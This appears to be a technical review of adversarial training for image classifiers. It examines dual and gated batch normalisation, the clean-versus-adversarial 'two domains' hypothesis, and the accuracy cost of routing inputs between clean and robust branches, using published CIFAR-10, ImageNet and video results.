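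The last row also shows that a network with separate statistics does not always need to know the input type. At 8/255, it was equally robust with either set of statistics and classified 89.22% of clean images correctly with the clean set, so it could have used the clean set for every input. When Zhang and colleagues separated the affine parameters instead, the clean branch had a robust accuracy of only 0.04%. At this budget, then, separating the scales and offsets, rather than the statistics, makes the branches specialise so strongly that the choice between them matters. At 16/255, the clean statistics gave no robustness, so using them for every input fails against larger perturbations.

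Zhang and colleagues also swapped the statistics during training, standardising adversarial images with the means and variances of clean images and vice versa. At 16/255, the branch that handled adversarial images reached 22.40% under AutoAttack, compared with 22.51% for the usual arrangement, a figure they report as 23.14% in their comparison of separate parts. They also trained a network on adversarial images alone while taking the statistics from clean images, and its robustness under PGD-10 was again similar to that of the usual method.

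Adversarial images therefore don't need their own statistics. If a network can become robust with either clean or adversarial statistics, it is hard to see why mixing the two should reduce robust accuracy to 0.48%. However, the swapped network still had a separate scale and offset for each kind of image, and these could adapt to the unusual statistics. The shared network could not adapt this way because it used the same scale and offset for both kinds.

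Zhang and colleagues then repeated the test with normalisation layers that use no batch statistics, such as instance normalisation, which standardises each channel of each image separately. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 16/255.

| Network and normalisation | Shared affine parameters | Separate affine parameters, more robust branch |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, layer normalisation | 11.80% | 16.90% |
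| ResNet, group normalisation | 14.50% | 18.30% |
| ResNet, instance normalisation | 1.20% | 16.10% |
| Vision transformer, layer normalisation | 1.84% | 12.44% |

Separate affine parameters helped in every case, as Rebuffi and colleagues had found on ImageNet. But the ResNets with layer and group normalisation kept much of their robustness even when they shared everything, whereas the batch-normalised ResNet kept almost none. Avoiding mixed statistics may explain part of that difference, but it can't explain all of it, because the ResNet with instance normalisation and the vision transformer also avoid them and did little better than the batch-normalised ResNet. Wang and colleagues saw a similarly small benefit on ImageNet at 8/255. Replacing batch with instance normalisation in a 26-layer ResNet raised accuracy from 10.55% to 11.06% under PGD and from 52.65% to 56.78% on clean images.

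### A flaw in the evidence for two domains

Xie and Yuille's most direct evidence for two domains was a plot showing that the means and variances stored in the two sets of normalisation layers differed clearly. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that the two sets also had different scales and offsets. These change the inputs to later normalisation layers, so they could contribute to the difference in stored statistics along with the images. Wang and colleagues published a similar plot with a larger version of this problem, because their clean and adversarial statistics came from two separately trained networks, in which all the weights could differ.

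To isolate the effect of the images, Zhang and colleagues sent both clean and adversarial images through both branches and recalculated the statistics. In the 20 channels they plotted from an early layer, the two kinds of images had almost equal means and variances when they passed through the same affine parameters (scales and offsets), but the statistics were far apart when the affine parameters differed. They also measured the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one distribution has to shift to match another. In the robust branch, the distance between clean and adversarial statistics was close to zero in every layer, while the distance between the two branches' affine parameters was large.

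A small distance in the robust branch is expected, because adversarial training teaches that branch to respond to an attacked image much as it would to the original. The result for the clean branch is more informative, but the plot shows only an early layer, where a perturbation has had little chance to grow. The measurements also come from a small network on CIFAR-10, whereas Xie and Yuille used ResNet-152 on ImageNet. The measurements show that the original plot is poor evidence for two domains, but not how large the gap is in large networks.

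Recalculating the statistics also tests which part of a trained layer determines robustness. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for networks whose statistics change while their weights and affine parameters stay fixed.

| Affine parameters | Source of the statistics | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Adversarial images in the robust branch (usual) | 46.19% | 22.51% |
| Adversarial | Clean images in the robust branch (recalculated) | 46.55% | 24.40% |
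| Adversarial | Clean images in the clean branch (swapped) | 9.16% | 9.80% |
| Clean | Clean images in the clean branch (usual) | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| Clean | Adversarial images in the clean branch (recalculated) | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The robust branch worked equally well with statistics from clean or adversarial images, as long as the images had passed through that branch. It did badly with statistics from the clean branch, which is in effect a different network. No choice of statistics made the clean branch robust. Statistics therefore have to match the branch that uses them, but the affine parameters determine whether that branch is robust.

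### Evidence for two competing tasks

Networks that do two tasks commonly share most of their layers and have a separate final layer for each task. Zhang and colleagues tried this with ResNet-18 at 16/255. They used one ordinary set of batch normalisation layers for all images and two final linear layers, one trained on clean images and one on adversarial images. The final layer trained on adversarial images reached 60.72% clean accuracy and 16.50% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The one trained on clean images reached 91.43% and 1.30%.

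These networks still mixed the statistics of clean and adversarial images in every normalisation layer, yet robust accuracy rose from 0.48% to 16.50%. This suggests that mixed statistics are not the main problem. Robust accuracy was about six points higher with dual batch normalisation, perhaps because it lets the branches differ throughout the network and not only at the end. Zhang and colleagues also restored robustness without any separate parts, by adding a loss that keeps the network's outputs for the clean and adversarial versions of an image close together.

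Tareen and colleagues found a comparable benefit from separate output layers in their multi-width network, with gains of up to 9.01 points in robust accuracy on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. This is only an analogy, because each output layer is for a different width, not a different input type. However, the same network has separate normalisation layers for clean and adversarial inputs, which they justify by a mismatch between the two distributions.

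The conflict between tasks can also be measured without changing any normalisation layers. Let $g_c$ be the gradient of the clean loss with respect to the shared weights and $g_a$ the gradient of the adversarial loss. A small training step of size $\eta$ that follows only the clean gradient changes the adversarial loss by about

$$\Delta L_a \approx -\eta\, g_c \cdot g_a .$$

If the two gradients point in opposing directions, the product is negative and the step increases the adversarial loss. *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (2024) reports this conflict on a synthetic dataset, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and gives a theoretical argument that it grows with the perturbation budget. Its measure of conflict depends on the lengths of both gradients and the angle between them. Growing conflict would fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that separate statistics were no longer enough at 16/255, but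 separate affine parameters were sufficient.

Waseda and colleagues accept both explanations. They train their network with an added loss that makes it represent an image and its adversarial version similarly. In its basic form, this loss had a gradient opposed to that of the classification loss in more than 40% of the parameters. They reduced the conflict by letting the loss adjust only the adversarial representation, and they used separate batch normalisation to avoid mixing the statistics of clean and adversarial images. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, changing the loss alone lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.50% to 45.21%. Separate normalisation alone raised it to 47.96%, and the two together raised it to 49.30%.

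Separate normalisation improved robustness in all four combinations of network and dataset that Waseda and colleagues tested, but it hardly changed the measured similarity between the gradients. It must therefore have helped in some way other than removing the conflict between gradients. They concluded that it solved the problem of mixed distributions, but their experiment cannot establish this because it separated the affine parameters along with the statistics.

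The two explanations also overlap. Both tasks use the same photographs and labels, and they differ in whether an attacker has changed the image. Rebuffi and colleagues, whose results did most to undermine the role of separate statistics, still call clean and adversarial images two domains. Their experiments are evidence against one specific mechanism, the faulty estimation of means and variances, but they are compatible with the idea that the two kinds of image need different processing, which is close to the two-task hypothesis.

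### What this means for detection

If adversarial images strongly shifted the means and variances inside a network, a detector could simply check those values. They do cause some shift. In *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020) compared a network's stored statistics with those of attacked mini-batches and found that they did not match. Using the attacked mini-batch's statistics at test time raised accuracy on adversarial images but lowered it on clean ones.

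However, random noise causes a similar shift. Zhang and colleagues compared adversarial perturbations with random noise of the same size on a ResNet-18 trained only on clean CIFAR-10 images. At a size of 16/255, noise lowered the network's accuracy from 94.0% to 86.6%, while the attack lowered it to zero. Yet the attack did not move the network's statistics noticeably farther from their values on clean images than the noise did.

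A linear classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose its score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, with weights that all have the same size $w$ but different signs. An attacker who moves every number by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction changes the score by $3072\,\epsilon w$. If each number instead moves by $\epsilon$ in a random direction, most of the changes cancel and the score typically moves by about $\sqrt{3072}\,\epsilon w$, or $55\,\epsilon w$. The attack therefore has about 55 times the effect of random noise of the same size.

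An attack can therefore change the output a lot without shifting feature statistics much. A detector that relied on channel means and variances might flag noisy photographs about as often as attacked ones. But means and variances summarize the activations only roughly, and a detector can use finer patterns. To support the view that clean and adversarial images come from two domains, Xie and Yuille cited trained classifiers that distinguished between them.

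## What happens when nothing tells the network which kind of input it has?

A network with dual batch normalisation needs both an image and a choice of branch to produce a label. During training, the training program makes the adversarial images itself, so it can select the branch automatically. At test time, nothing indicates whether an image is clean or adversarial. Reporting the clean branch's accuracy on clean images alongside the robust branch's accuracy on adversarial ones therefore relies on the known-input-type assumption, which is that someone can tell the network which kind of input it has received.

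Researchers do not believe that, in practice, anything will tell the network whether an input is clean or adversarial. Wang and colleagues write that there is "no oracle to tell us whether a test image is clean or adversarial", where an oracle is an imaginary source of correct answers. Waseda and colleagues criticise earlier methods for needing "test-time oracle selection".

### How papers report accuracy without the input type

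Xie and Yuille tested each branch separately. Their main comparison gives the clean branch's accuracy on clean inputs and the robust branch's accuracy on adversarial inputs. Both figures are correct, but they describe different settings of the network.

AdvProp uses the clean branch for every image, which assumes that nobody attacks the network. Wang and colleagues point out that AdvProp's first author chose the robust branch in another paper, and that the choice depended on which accuracy mattered in each.

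Researchers also choose one branch for a whole test set. They use the main layers for photographs that resemble the training images and the auxiliary layers for images that differ more, such as sketches. They judge how different a set is by how much a network's accuracy drops on it. This method doesn't work for attacks, because measuring the drop requires the correct labels, and a single adversarial image may arrive among thousands of clean ones.

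Because Waseda and colleagues use the robust branch for every input, their two accuracies describe the same classifier. *RobustBench* also reports both accuracies for a single classifier. One of its 2021 entries, a WideResNet-70-16 that processes every image in the same way, has 92.23% clean accuracy and 66.58% accuracy under AutoAttack.

### What the wrong branch costs

Zhang and colleagues tested both branches on both kinds of input. The table shows their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack.

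| Budget | Branch | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | Clean | 94.91% | 0.10% |
| 8/255 | Robust | 82.77% | 46.19% |
| 16/255 | Clean | 94.18% | 0.00% |
| 16/255 | Robust | 61.84% | 23.14% |

At 8/255, using the wrong branch lowers accuracy by 12.14 points on clean images and by 46.09 points on adversarial ones. The clean branch has almost no robustness, and just ten steps of PGD reduce its accuracy to 0.32%. A network with two final layers instead of two sets of normalisation layers behaved the same way, so the problem is not specific to batch normalisation.

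On ImageNet, the accuracy lost by sending clean images to the adversarial branch ranged from about 2 percentage points in the EfficientNet-B7 of Xie and colleagues to about 15 in Xie and Yuille's ResNet-152. Sending adversarial images to the clean branch lowers accuracy much more. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-26 on perturbations of up to 8/255. Its clean branch classified 69.71% of clean images correctly, but it classified no images correctly when they were attacked with APGD-CE, one of the two versions of PGD in AutoAttack.

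### Why the best two figures do not belong together

The first network in the table has 94.91% clean accuracy with its clean branch and 46.19% robust accuracy with its robust branch. Neither branch achieves both, so a system would need a router to select the branch for each image. The router could be a learned gate or a detector with a threshold, but for the system to achieve both accuracies, the router would have to choose correctly every time, even for images that an attacker had designed to mislead it.

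An imperfect router gives lower figures. Let $m_c$ be the share of clean inputs that it sends to the robust branch and $m_a$ the share of adversarial inputs that it sends to the clean branch. If routing errors are independent of classification errors, the accuracies are

$$A_{\text{clean}} = (1-m_c)\cdot 94.91\% + m_c\cdot 82.77\%,$$

$$A_{\text{robust}} = (1-m_a)\cdot 46.19\% + m_a\cdot 0.10\%.$$

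If the router misdirects 5% of clean inputs and half of adversarial ones, clean accuracy drops only slightly, to about 94.3%, but robust accuracy falls by half, to about 23.1%.

The simplest alternative is to use a robust network for every input. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy without a router, although it is much larger than ResNet-18. Using only robust models still lowers clean accuracy, especially on harder datasets. The table compares the average clean accuracy of the ten most robust models with that of the best ordinary model.

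| Dataset and budget | Ten most robust models | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.65% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 74.87% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 77.94% | 91.00% |

Part of each gap comes from the best ordinary models having different architectures from the adversarially trained ones. Even so, a working router could recover a lot of accuracy on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

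### Weighing the two routing errors

Because the two routing errors have different costs, a router should not simply choose the more likely input type. Suppose it estimates that an image is adversarial with probability $p$. For the network trained at 8/255, the robust branch gives the higher expected accuracy when

$$46.09\,p > 12.14\,(1-p), \quad\text{or}\quad p > 0.21 .$$

The robust branch is therefore the better choice even for many images that are probably clean. At 16/255, by contrast, the robust branch is so inaccurate on clean images that choosing the wrong branch loses more accuracy on them (32.34 points) than on adversarial images (23.14 points), so the threshold rises to 0.58.

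The same calculation applies to a system without a router. If fewer than 21% of inputs are adversarial, the 8/255 network classifies more inputs correctly by always using the clean branch than by always using the robust one. With 1% adversarial inputs, the clean branch would be right about 94.0% of the time and the robust branch 82.4%. However, average accuracy is a poor guide when attackers choose their targets. An upload filter's accuracy on other people's photographs does not help it stop someone who is trying to get one banned picture through.

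### Routing errors and classification errors can coincide

The routing example assumed that the two kinds of error were independent. Without that assumption, we know only that clean accuracy is between 89.9% and 99.9%, because redirecting 5% of clean images can change at most 5% of the labels. Accuracy would be near the bottom of that range if the router misdirected images that only the clean branch could classify, such as ones with unusual textures.

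Robust accuracy could be anywhere from almost zero to about 46%, depending on which attacked images the router sends to the clean branch. The robust branch correctly classifies 46.19% of attacked images. Accuracy would fall to almost zero if all of these were in the half that the router misdirects, but would stay at about 46% if the router misdirected only images that the robust branch would misclassify.

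The two robust accuracies in the calculation also come from separate attacks, because AutoAttack tests one classifier at a time. An image designed to fool the robust branch might not fool the clean branch. An attacker who knows about the router can search for images that the router sends to a branch they fool, which pushes the result towards the bottom of the range.

### When is a routed classifier robust?

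Write $f_c$ for the label from the clean branch, $f_a$ for the label from the robust branch, and $r(x)$ for the router's choice, which is either $c$ or $a$. The whole system is then

$$F(x) = f_{r(x)}(x).$$

By the usual definition, $F$ is robust at an image $x$ with correct label $y$ if it gives that label to every image within the budget. Substituting the formula for $F$ gives the condition

$$f_{r(x')}(x') = y \quad\text{for every } x' \in B(x,\epsilon).$$

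The router also receives the altered image $x'$, so altering the image can change the router's choice. An attack succeeds if it finds an $x'$ that fools whichever branch the router sends it to. For the ResNet-18 trained at 8/255, AutoAttack fooled the clean branch within the budget on 99.9% of test images. To make the system robust at one of these images, the router must keep every $x'$ within the budget that fools the clean branch away from that branch.

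The number of routing errors matters less than where they occur. In a simple example, an attacker can alter a picture of a cat in only two ways. The robust branch labels both altered pictures correctly, but the clean branch mislabels the second. If the router sends the first to the robust branch and the second to the clean branch, the attacker can succeed by using the second. If the router sends the first to the clean branch and the second to the robust branch, both attacks fail, even though it has still sent one altered picture to the wrong branch.

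The condition also shows why a router cannot just ignore small changes. Since $B(x,\epsilon)$ includes the unaltered image $x$, a router that makes the same choice for every image in $B(x,\epsilon)$ sends $x$ and its adversarial versions to the same branch. If that is the robust branch, the clean image gets none of the clean branch's extra accuracy, and if it is the clean branch, the system is almost never robust. To use the clean branch for $x$ and still be robust there, the router has to send every image in $B(x,\epsilon)$ that the clean branch misclassifies to the robust branch.

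Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, measure robustness by the average worst-case loss, which adversarial training tries to minimise. For a routed system this is the worst-case loss of $F$ as a whole, so the attack must target the router and both branches together. Good results for the robust branch alone, or for a router facing attacks that ignore it, do not establish that the system is robust. They also see no justification for testing only against an attacker who is unaware of the defence, so keeping the router secret is not an adequate answer.

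### Routers with guarantees

Some routed classifiers come with a proof that the condition holds for particular images. Müller, Balunovic and Vechev (2021), in *Certify or Predict*, combined an accurate network that has no guarantees with a robust network whose answers can be proved stable. With $S(x)$ equal to 1 when the selector chooses the robust network and 0 otherwise, the design is

$$F(x) = S(x)\,F_{\text{robust}}(x) + (1-S(x))\,F_{\text{accurate}}(x).$$

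In *Robust and Accurate*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022) extended this to larger networks using randomised smoothing, which labels many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and takes a majority vote. If the vote is clear enough, a theorem gives a radius within which no change to the image can alter the result. They calculated one radius for the selector and another for the robust network. The system's answer is guaranteed only when the selector chooses the robust network, and only up to the smaller radius.

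If the selector's vote is too close to certify a choice, the system returns the label both networks agree on, or gives no answer if they disagree.

Their selector chooses the robust network when that network's class probabilities are concentrated on a few classes, which suggests that its answer is stable. It does this without trying to detect attacks, so clean images that meet the test also go to the less accurate network.

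On ImageNet, Horváth and colleagues measured certified accuracy, the share of images that the system labels correctly with a guarantee that the label stays the same within a chosen radius. The table uses a radius of 1.0 in $\ell_2$ distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to pixel values. These figures are not comparable with robust accuracies at 8/255. A higher threshold sends more images to the robust network.

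| Selector threshold | Clean accuracy | Images with a guaranteed choice of the robust network | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 (always accurate network) | 83.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | 80.0% | 31.8% | 28.2% |
| 0.3 | 68.8% | 62.8% | 39.2% |
| 1.0 (always robust network) | 57.2% | 100.0% | 42.2% |

At a threshold of 0.1, the system keeps two thirds of the robust network's certified accuracy and loses only 3.4 points of clean accuracy, because many images that the robust network cannot certify go to the accurate network. The system labels 80.0% of clean images correctly, but only 28.2% of all clean images have a guarantee that an attacker can't change the correct label.

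### Testing the router and the branches separately

Mixture-of-experts networks, in which a router sends each input through some of several sub-networks called experts, have the same two points of failure. *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) classifies attacks by whether they change the router's selection and whether they make the selected path misclassify the input. An attack can do either without the other, so making the router robust is not enough. A robust router also did not automatically stay robust when the experts were trained further. A router that uses the internal features of a dual-branch network could have the same problem, because retraining the network changes those features.

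*Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (2025) compares attacks on the whole system, on the experts and on the router. Accuracy stayed above 50% on both datasets when the attack targeted the router. The experts were much more vulnerable, which the paper attributes to their greater complexity. The result may not carry over to dual-branch networks, because the clean branch has almost no robustness and an attacker who gets an image routed there can easily fool it.

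## Can the network guess the input type and pick its own branch?

A gate is a learned component that estimates what kind of input the network has received, then selects or weights the branches to match. In 2020 two groups added gates to networks with separate batch normalisation layers. Both used a separate branch for each of several kinds of attack, instead of one branch for all adversarial inputs.

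Robustness to one kind of attack often doesn't carry over to another. In *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos*, Lo and Patel (2020) trained a video classifier against PGD with a budget of 4/255. The classifier got 49.0% of videos right under that attack, but only 5.0% when the attacker instead pasted a small adversarial rectangle onto each frame.

### MultiBN: one detector in front of the network

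Lo and Patel's network, MultiBN, recognises human actions in short videos. It has three batch normalisation layers wherever an ordinary network has one. One is for clean videos, one for videos attacked with PGD and one for videos with an adversarial rectangle. A separate, smaller video classifier scores each video for the three types.

If the network switches on only the branch with the highest score, gradient descent cannot train the detector through that choice. A small change in the detector's weights usually leaves the same branch on top, so the classification loss does not change and its gradient is zero. Where the choice does flip, the output jumps and the gradient is undefined.

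Lo and Patel therefore replaced the hard choice with a smooth approximation called Gumbel-softmax, which gives branch $i$ the weight

$$\rho_i = \frac{\exp\left((\log \pi_i + G_i)/\tau\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left((\log \pi_j + G_j)/\tau\right)} .$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the detector's score for type $i$, treated as a probability, and $G_i$ is random noise from a Gumbel distribution. Picking the type with the largest $\log \pi_i + G_i$ selects type $i$ with probability exactly $\pi_i$, so the formula is a softened random draw, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how soft it is. Each normalisation layer then outputs $\sum_k \rho_k z_k$, where $z_k$ is the output of branch $k$.

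Suppose the detector gives the three types probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Without the noise, the leading branch gets more than 99.99% of the weight at $\tau = 0.1$. At $\tau = 1$, the value Lo and Patel used, the weights equal the probabilities. MultiBN therefore selects a single branch only when its detector is nearly certain, and otherwise blends the branches.

During training, the attacks target the whole system, including the gate. The loss is the sum of the classification errors on clean and attacked videos and 0.1 times the detector's error in predicting the input type. The detector therefore learns both from the known type of each training video and from how its weights affect the final label.

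### What the automatic choice costs

Lo and Patel also built a manual version in which the experimenter always picks the matching branch. They compared both versions on UCF-101, a set of 13,320 videos showing 101 kinds of action. They used the two attacks from training and two that the network was not trained on. Of these last two, adversarial framing alters a border around each frame, and the salt-and-pepper attack alters 100 scattered pixels per frame.

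Their strictest measure is union accuracy, the share of videos that the network classifies correctly in every version, clean and attacked. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) argues that a worst-case measure like this suits security better than an average, because an attacker can pick whichever perturbation works on a given input. The same paper introduced AVG, which trains an ordinary single-path network on all the attack types together.

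| Network | Clean | PGD | Rectangle | Framing (unseen) | Salt-and-pepper (unseen) | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89.0% | 3.3% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 8.4% | 0.0% |
| AVG, single path | 68.9% | 38.1% | 51.4% | 18.5% | 49.6% | 17.3% |
| MultiBN, manual choice | 83.7% | 46.4% | 65.6% | 57.0% | 60.4% | 40.7% |
| MultiBN, automatic gate | 74.2% | 44.6% | 58.6% | 44.3% | 53.7% | 34.8% |

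Without the oracle, clean accuracy falls by 9.5 points and union accuracy by 5.9 points. The gated network still has twice the union accuracy of the single-path network. On HMDB-51, a smaller set of action videos, both did badly, with 5.0% for MultiBN and 1.4% for AVG.

Wrong guesses by the gate probably don't explain most of the lost clean accuracy. In the manual network, even the PGD branch, which does worst on clean videos, classifies 79.0% of them correctly. A gate that sent every clean video there would therefore beat MultiBN's 74.2%. Other causes must account for more of the loss, perhaps blending the branches or training the network on attacks that pass through the gate. Lo and Patel do not report how often the detector identified the right type, so their experiment measures the accuracy lost through the automatic design as a whole, not through the gate's mistakes alone.

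The gate has to assign each unseen attack to the most similar known type, because its detector has no "none of these" option. This choice greatly affects accuracy. In the manual network, the rectangle branch classified 57.0% of framed videos correctly, while the PGD branch classified only 1.9%. For salt-and-pepper attacks, the PGD branch did better, with 60.4% against 26.6%. Accuracy on framing also dropped the most when the gate replaced manual selection, by 12.7 points, which suggests that the detector often failed to match framing to the rectangle attack.

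### Attacks made through one branch and classified by another

Lo and Patel next generated attacks using one branch and classified the resulting videos with a different one. The table shows accuracy under PGD.

| Branch that classifies the video | Attack made through the clean branch | Attack made through the PGD branch | Attack made through the rectangle branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 21.3% | 50.9% | 35.9% |
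| PGD | 72.6% | 46.4% | 70.5% |
| Rectangle | 46.4% | 52.3% | 23.5% |

Each branch did worst on attacks made through that branch, even though the three share all their convolutional filters. Lo and Patel conclude that the design offers some protection against an attacker who doesn't know which branch will process the video. But an attacker with a copy of the network also has the gate, and doesn't need to guess which branch it will pick.

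The table also shows that a routing error can help the defender. On videos attacked through the PGD branch, the clean branch was more accurate (50.9%) than the PGD branch (46.4%). The harm from a routing error therefore depends on which branch the attacker targeted, and a test that attacks a fixed branch will miss cases where the gate and the chosen branch fail together.

### Gated Batch Normalisation: a gate at every layer

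Liu, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Defending Multiple Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization*, studied image perturbations under $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ budgets, which measure the size of a change differently. The $\ell_1$ budget limits the sum of the absolute changes to the pixel values, so an attacker can change a few values a lot instead of making small changes to many values, as an $\ell_\infty$ attacker does.

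They extended Xie and Yuille's two-domain hypothesis to a multi-domain hypothesis, in which clean images and each type of adversarial image come from separate domains. For a linear classifier they could prove a version of this. The worst perturbation is then the same for every image in a class, so an attack shifts the whole class by one fixed vector. An $\ell_1$ attack puts the entire change into the most heavily weighted of the $d$ pixel values, and an $\ell_\infty$ attack changes all $d$ of them equally. With the same budget $\epsilon$ for both, the distance between the two shifted distributions is

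$$W_2 = \epsilon\sqrt{d-1} .$$

The result only shows that the distributions are not identical, as would be true of almost any two different perturbations. Liu and colleagues also plotted the means and variances stored by separate branches in a trained network and found clear differences. But separate scales and offsets in earlier layers also change these statistics, which is the same flaw that Zhang and colleagues identified in Xie and Yuille's plot. No separate scale or offset can have influenced the first normalisation layer, and there Liu and colleagues found the statistics "almost indistinguishable". They called this surprising, but one would expect it if the images themselves contribute little to the difference.

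Gated Batch Normalisation has four branches at each normalisation point, for clean, $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ inputs. Each point also has a small gate that predicts the input type from the activations arriving there. In each training step, PGD generates three attacked versions of a clean mini-batch, one for each norm, and each of the four batches passes through its own branch. The gates learn to predict the known type of each batch, while the rest of the network learns to classify the images using the correct branch.

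At test time, each gate outputs a confidence $g_k$ for each type, and the layer returns the weighted sum

$$\hat x = \sum_{k=0}^{3} g_k\, \hat x^{k},$$

where $\hat x^{k}$ is the input as normalised by branch $k$. Unlike MultiBN, the classifier first meets this blend after training has ended. This seems to do no harm. When Liu and colleagues used only the branch with the highest confidence, clean accuracy was 80.4% instead of 80.7%, and accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ PGD was 59.9% instead of 60.1%.

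The table gives results for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, with budgets of 12 for $\ell_1$, 0.5 for $\ell_2$ and 0.03 for $\ell_\infty$ (slightly below 8/255). For each perturbation type, it shows the lowest accuracy that any of several attacks produced. The last column counts an image only if the network classified it correctly under every attack. MSD is a single-path method that builds one training perturbation from all three types.

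| Network | Clean | $\ell_1$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_\infty$ | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Trained on clean and $\ell_\infty$ inputs | 84.2% | 17.9% | 50.3% | 42.1% | 17.8% |
| AVG, single path | 80.6% | 44.9% | 59.1% | 29.2% | 28.2% |
| MSD, single path | 79.1% | 43.7% | 58.9% | 38.0% | 37.9% |
| Dual batch normalisation with a gate | 79.4% | 44.9% | 20.8% | 40.1% | 20.7% |
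| Gated Batch Normalisation | 80.7% | 57.7% | 68.9% | 49.9% | 48.7% |

The row for dual batch normalisation comes closest to the problem of choosing between a clean and a robust branch. Liu and colleagues took Xie and Yuille's two sets of layers, sent all three attack types through the adversarial set, and added a two-way gate. The gated network was less robust overall than either single-path method and about as accurate on clean images. Its clean accuracy was more than ten points below that of ordinary training, so the gate did not recover the accuracy the clean branch is meant to provide.

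Gated Batch Normalisation also lost nine points of clean accuracy. Liu and colleagues do not report its accuracy with branches chosen by hand, but they do report how often the gates identified the input type correctly. In ResNet-20, the first gate was right for 79.7% of clean images and 85% to 89% of attacked ones, depending on the attack. These figures fell steadily with depth, reaching 62.7% for clean images and 63% to 69% for attacked ones at the last gate, compared with 25% for random guessing. The first gate did best even though means and variances barely differ between input types at that depth, so it must have used finer patterns in the activations.

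Unseen attack types were a weakness here as well. Leaving $\ell_2$ attacks out of training lowered accuracy under $\ell_2$ PGD from 69.5% to 41.8%, below the 59.2% of the single-path AVG network, which was trained on $\ell_2$ attacks. Gating also slowed the network, which took 2.0 seconds to classify 10,000 images, compared with 0.6 seconds for AVG.

### How well did these gates stand up to testing?

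MultiBN's main results come from attacks of only five steps, which cannot distinguish a robust network from one that withstands PGD but fails under AutoAttack. In its image experiments on CIFAR-10, a gated ResNet-18 reached 94.2% clean accuracy, almost the same as an undefended network, and 49.7% under PGD at 8/255. The gate would match a perfect oracle if these figures were reliable, but single-path MSD scored 93.0% and 52.7% on the same test. The ResNet-18 that Zhang and colleagues trained with the hybrid loss did equally well under ten steps of PGD, and AutoAttack then showed that it was not robust.

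Lo and Patel tried an attack designed to mislead the detector and the classifier at once. Accuracy rose as the attack put more weight on the detector, so the plain attack was the strongest. They took this as a sign that the defence holds, but it is weak evidence because the plain attack already works through the gate and can exploit a change of branch whenever that raises the classification loss. Putting weight on the detector encourages the attack to fool it even when this doesn't raise the classification loss. This may send the video to a branch that classifies it correctly, as happened in the experiments with mismatched branches.

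MultiBN also passed sanity checks from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Attacks with many steps were more effective than one-step attacks, attacks with access to the network were more effective than attacks made on a different network, and unlimited perturbations reduced accuracy to zero.

Liu and colleagues tested their network against a much wider range of attacks, including 1,000 steps of PGD and, for $\ell_\infty$, AutoAttack. But Gated Batch Normalisation does not clearly pass the check on the number of steps. A single gradient step lowered its accuracy to 56.0%, while 1,000 steps of PGD lowered it only to 58.1%. For a network trained with TRADES, the same two attacks gave 55.2% and 48.1%, with the longer attack stronger, as is usual. The reversal appeared in all three architectures they tried on CIFAR-10, and it suggests that the gated network's gradients point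 long attacks in the wrong direction.

The AutoAttack results support the same conclusion. Each of its four attacks alone left the gated network with an accuracy between 58.9% and 70.2%, but together they reduced it to 50.9%. Each attack must have failed on many images where another succeeded. With TRADES, the strongest single attack brought accuracy within 2.3 points of the result for the full ensemble. Some other entries in this comparison cannot be right. The gated dual network scores 14.5% under Square Attack alone but 40.8% under the full ensemble, which includes Square Attack. If the lower figure is correct, this network is even weaker than the main results suggest.

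Liu and colleagues also tested two attacks designed for this defence. The first altered attacked images a second time to make every gate misidentify them. The gates became less accurate, but the network still classified 71% to 73% of the images correctly. The second generated attacks through each branch in turn, which left accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ PGD at 59% to 61%. Liu and colleagues read both results as signs of robustness, but both attacks were weaker than AutoAttack, a standard attack that does not target the gates and had already reduced the same network's accuracy to 50.9%.

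No other group appears to have published a re-evaluation of Gated Batch Normalisation. The 48.7% figure is probably too high, given the warning signs here and Croce and Hein's finding that nearly all the published figures they checked were too high.

### Learned routers in 2025 and 2026

Some recent systems choose between branches without training a gate. Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, combine two adversarially tuned networks with one trained on clean images, and let each network's own confidence set its weight. If $m_i$ is the highest class probability that network $i$ outputs, its weight is proportional to

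$$c_i = m_i\, e^{3(m_i - 0.5)} .$$

Under the formula, a network that is 95% confident gets about 4.5 times the weight of one that is 60% confident. The idea is that the clean network will be sure of clean images and unsure of attacked ones. In a test on photographs of animals, adding the clean network raised clean accuracy from 84.51% to 91.66% and robust accuracy from 72.47% to 74.71%. But in the main experiments, the attacker knows the training method and data behind a public network and does not have the finished system. An attacker who does have it can look for images on which the clean network is confidently wrong, and the formula would then favour the wrong answer.

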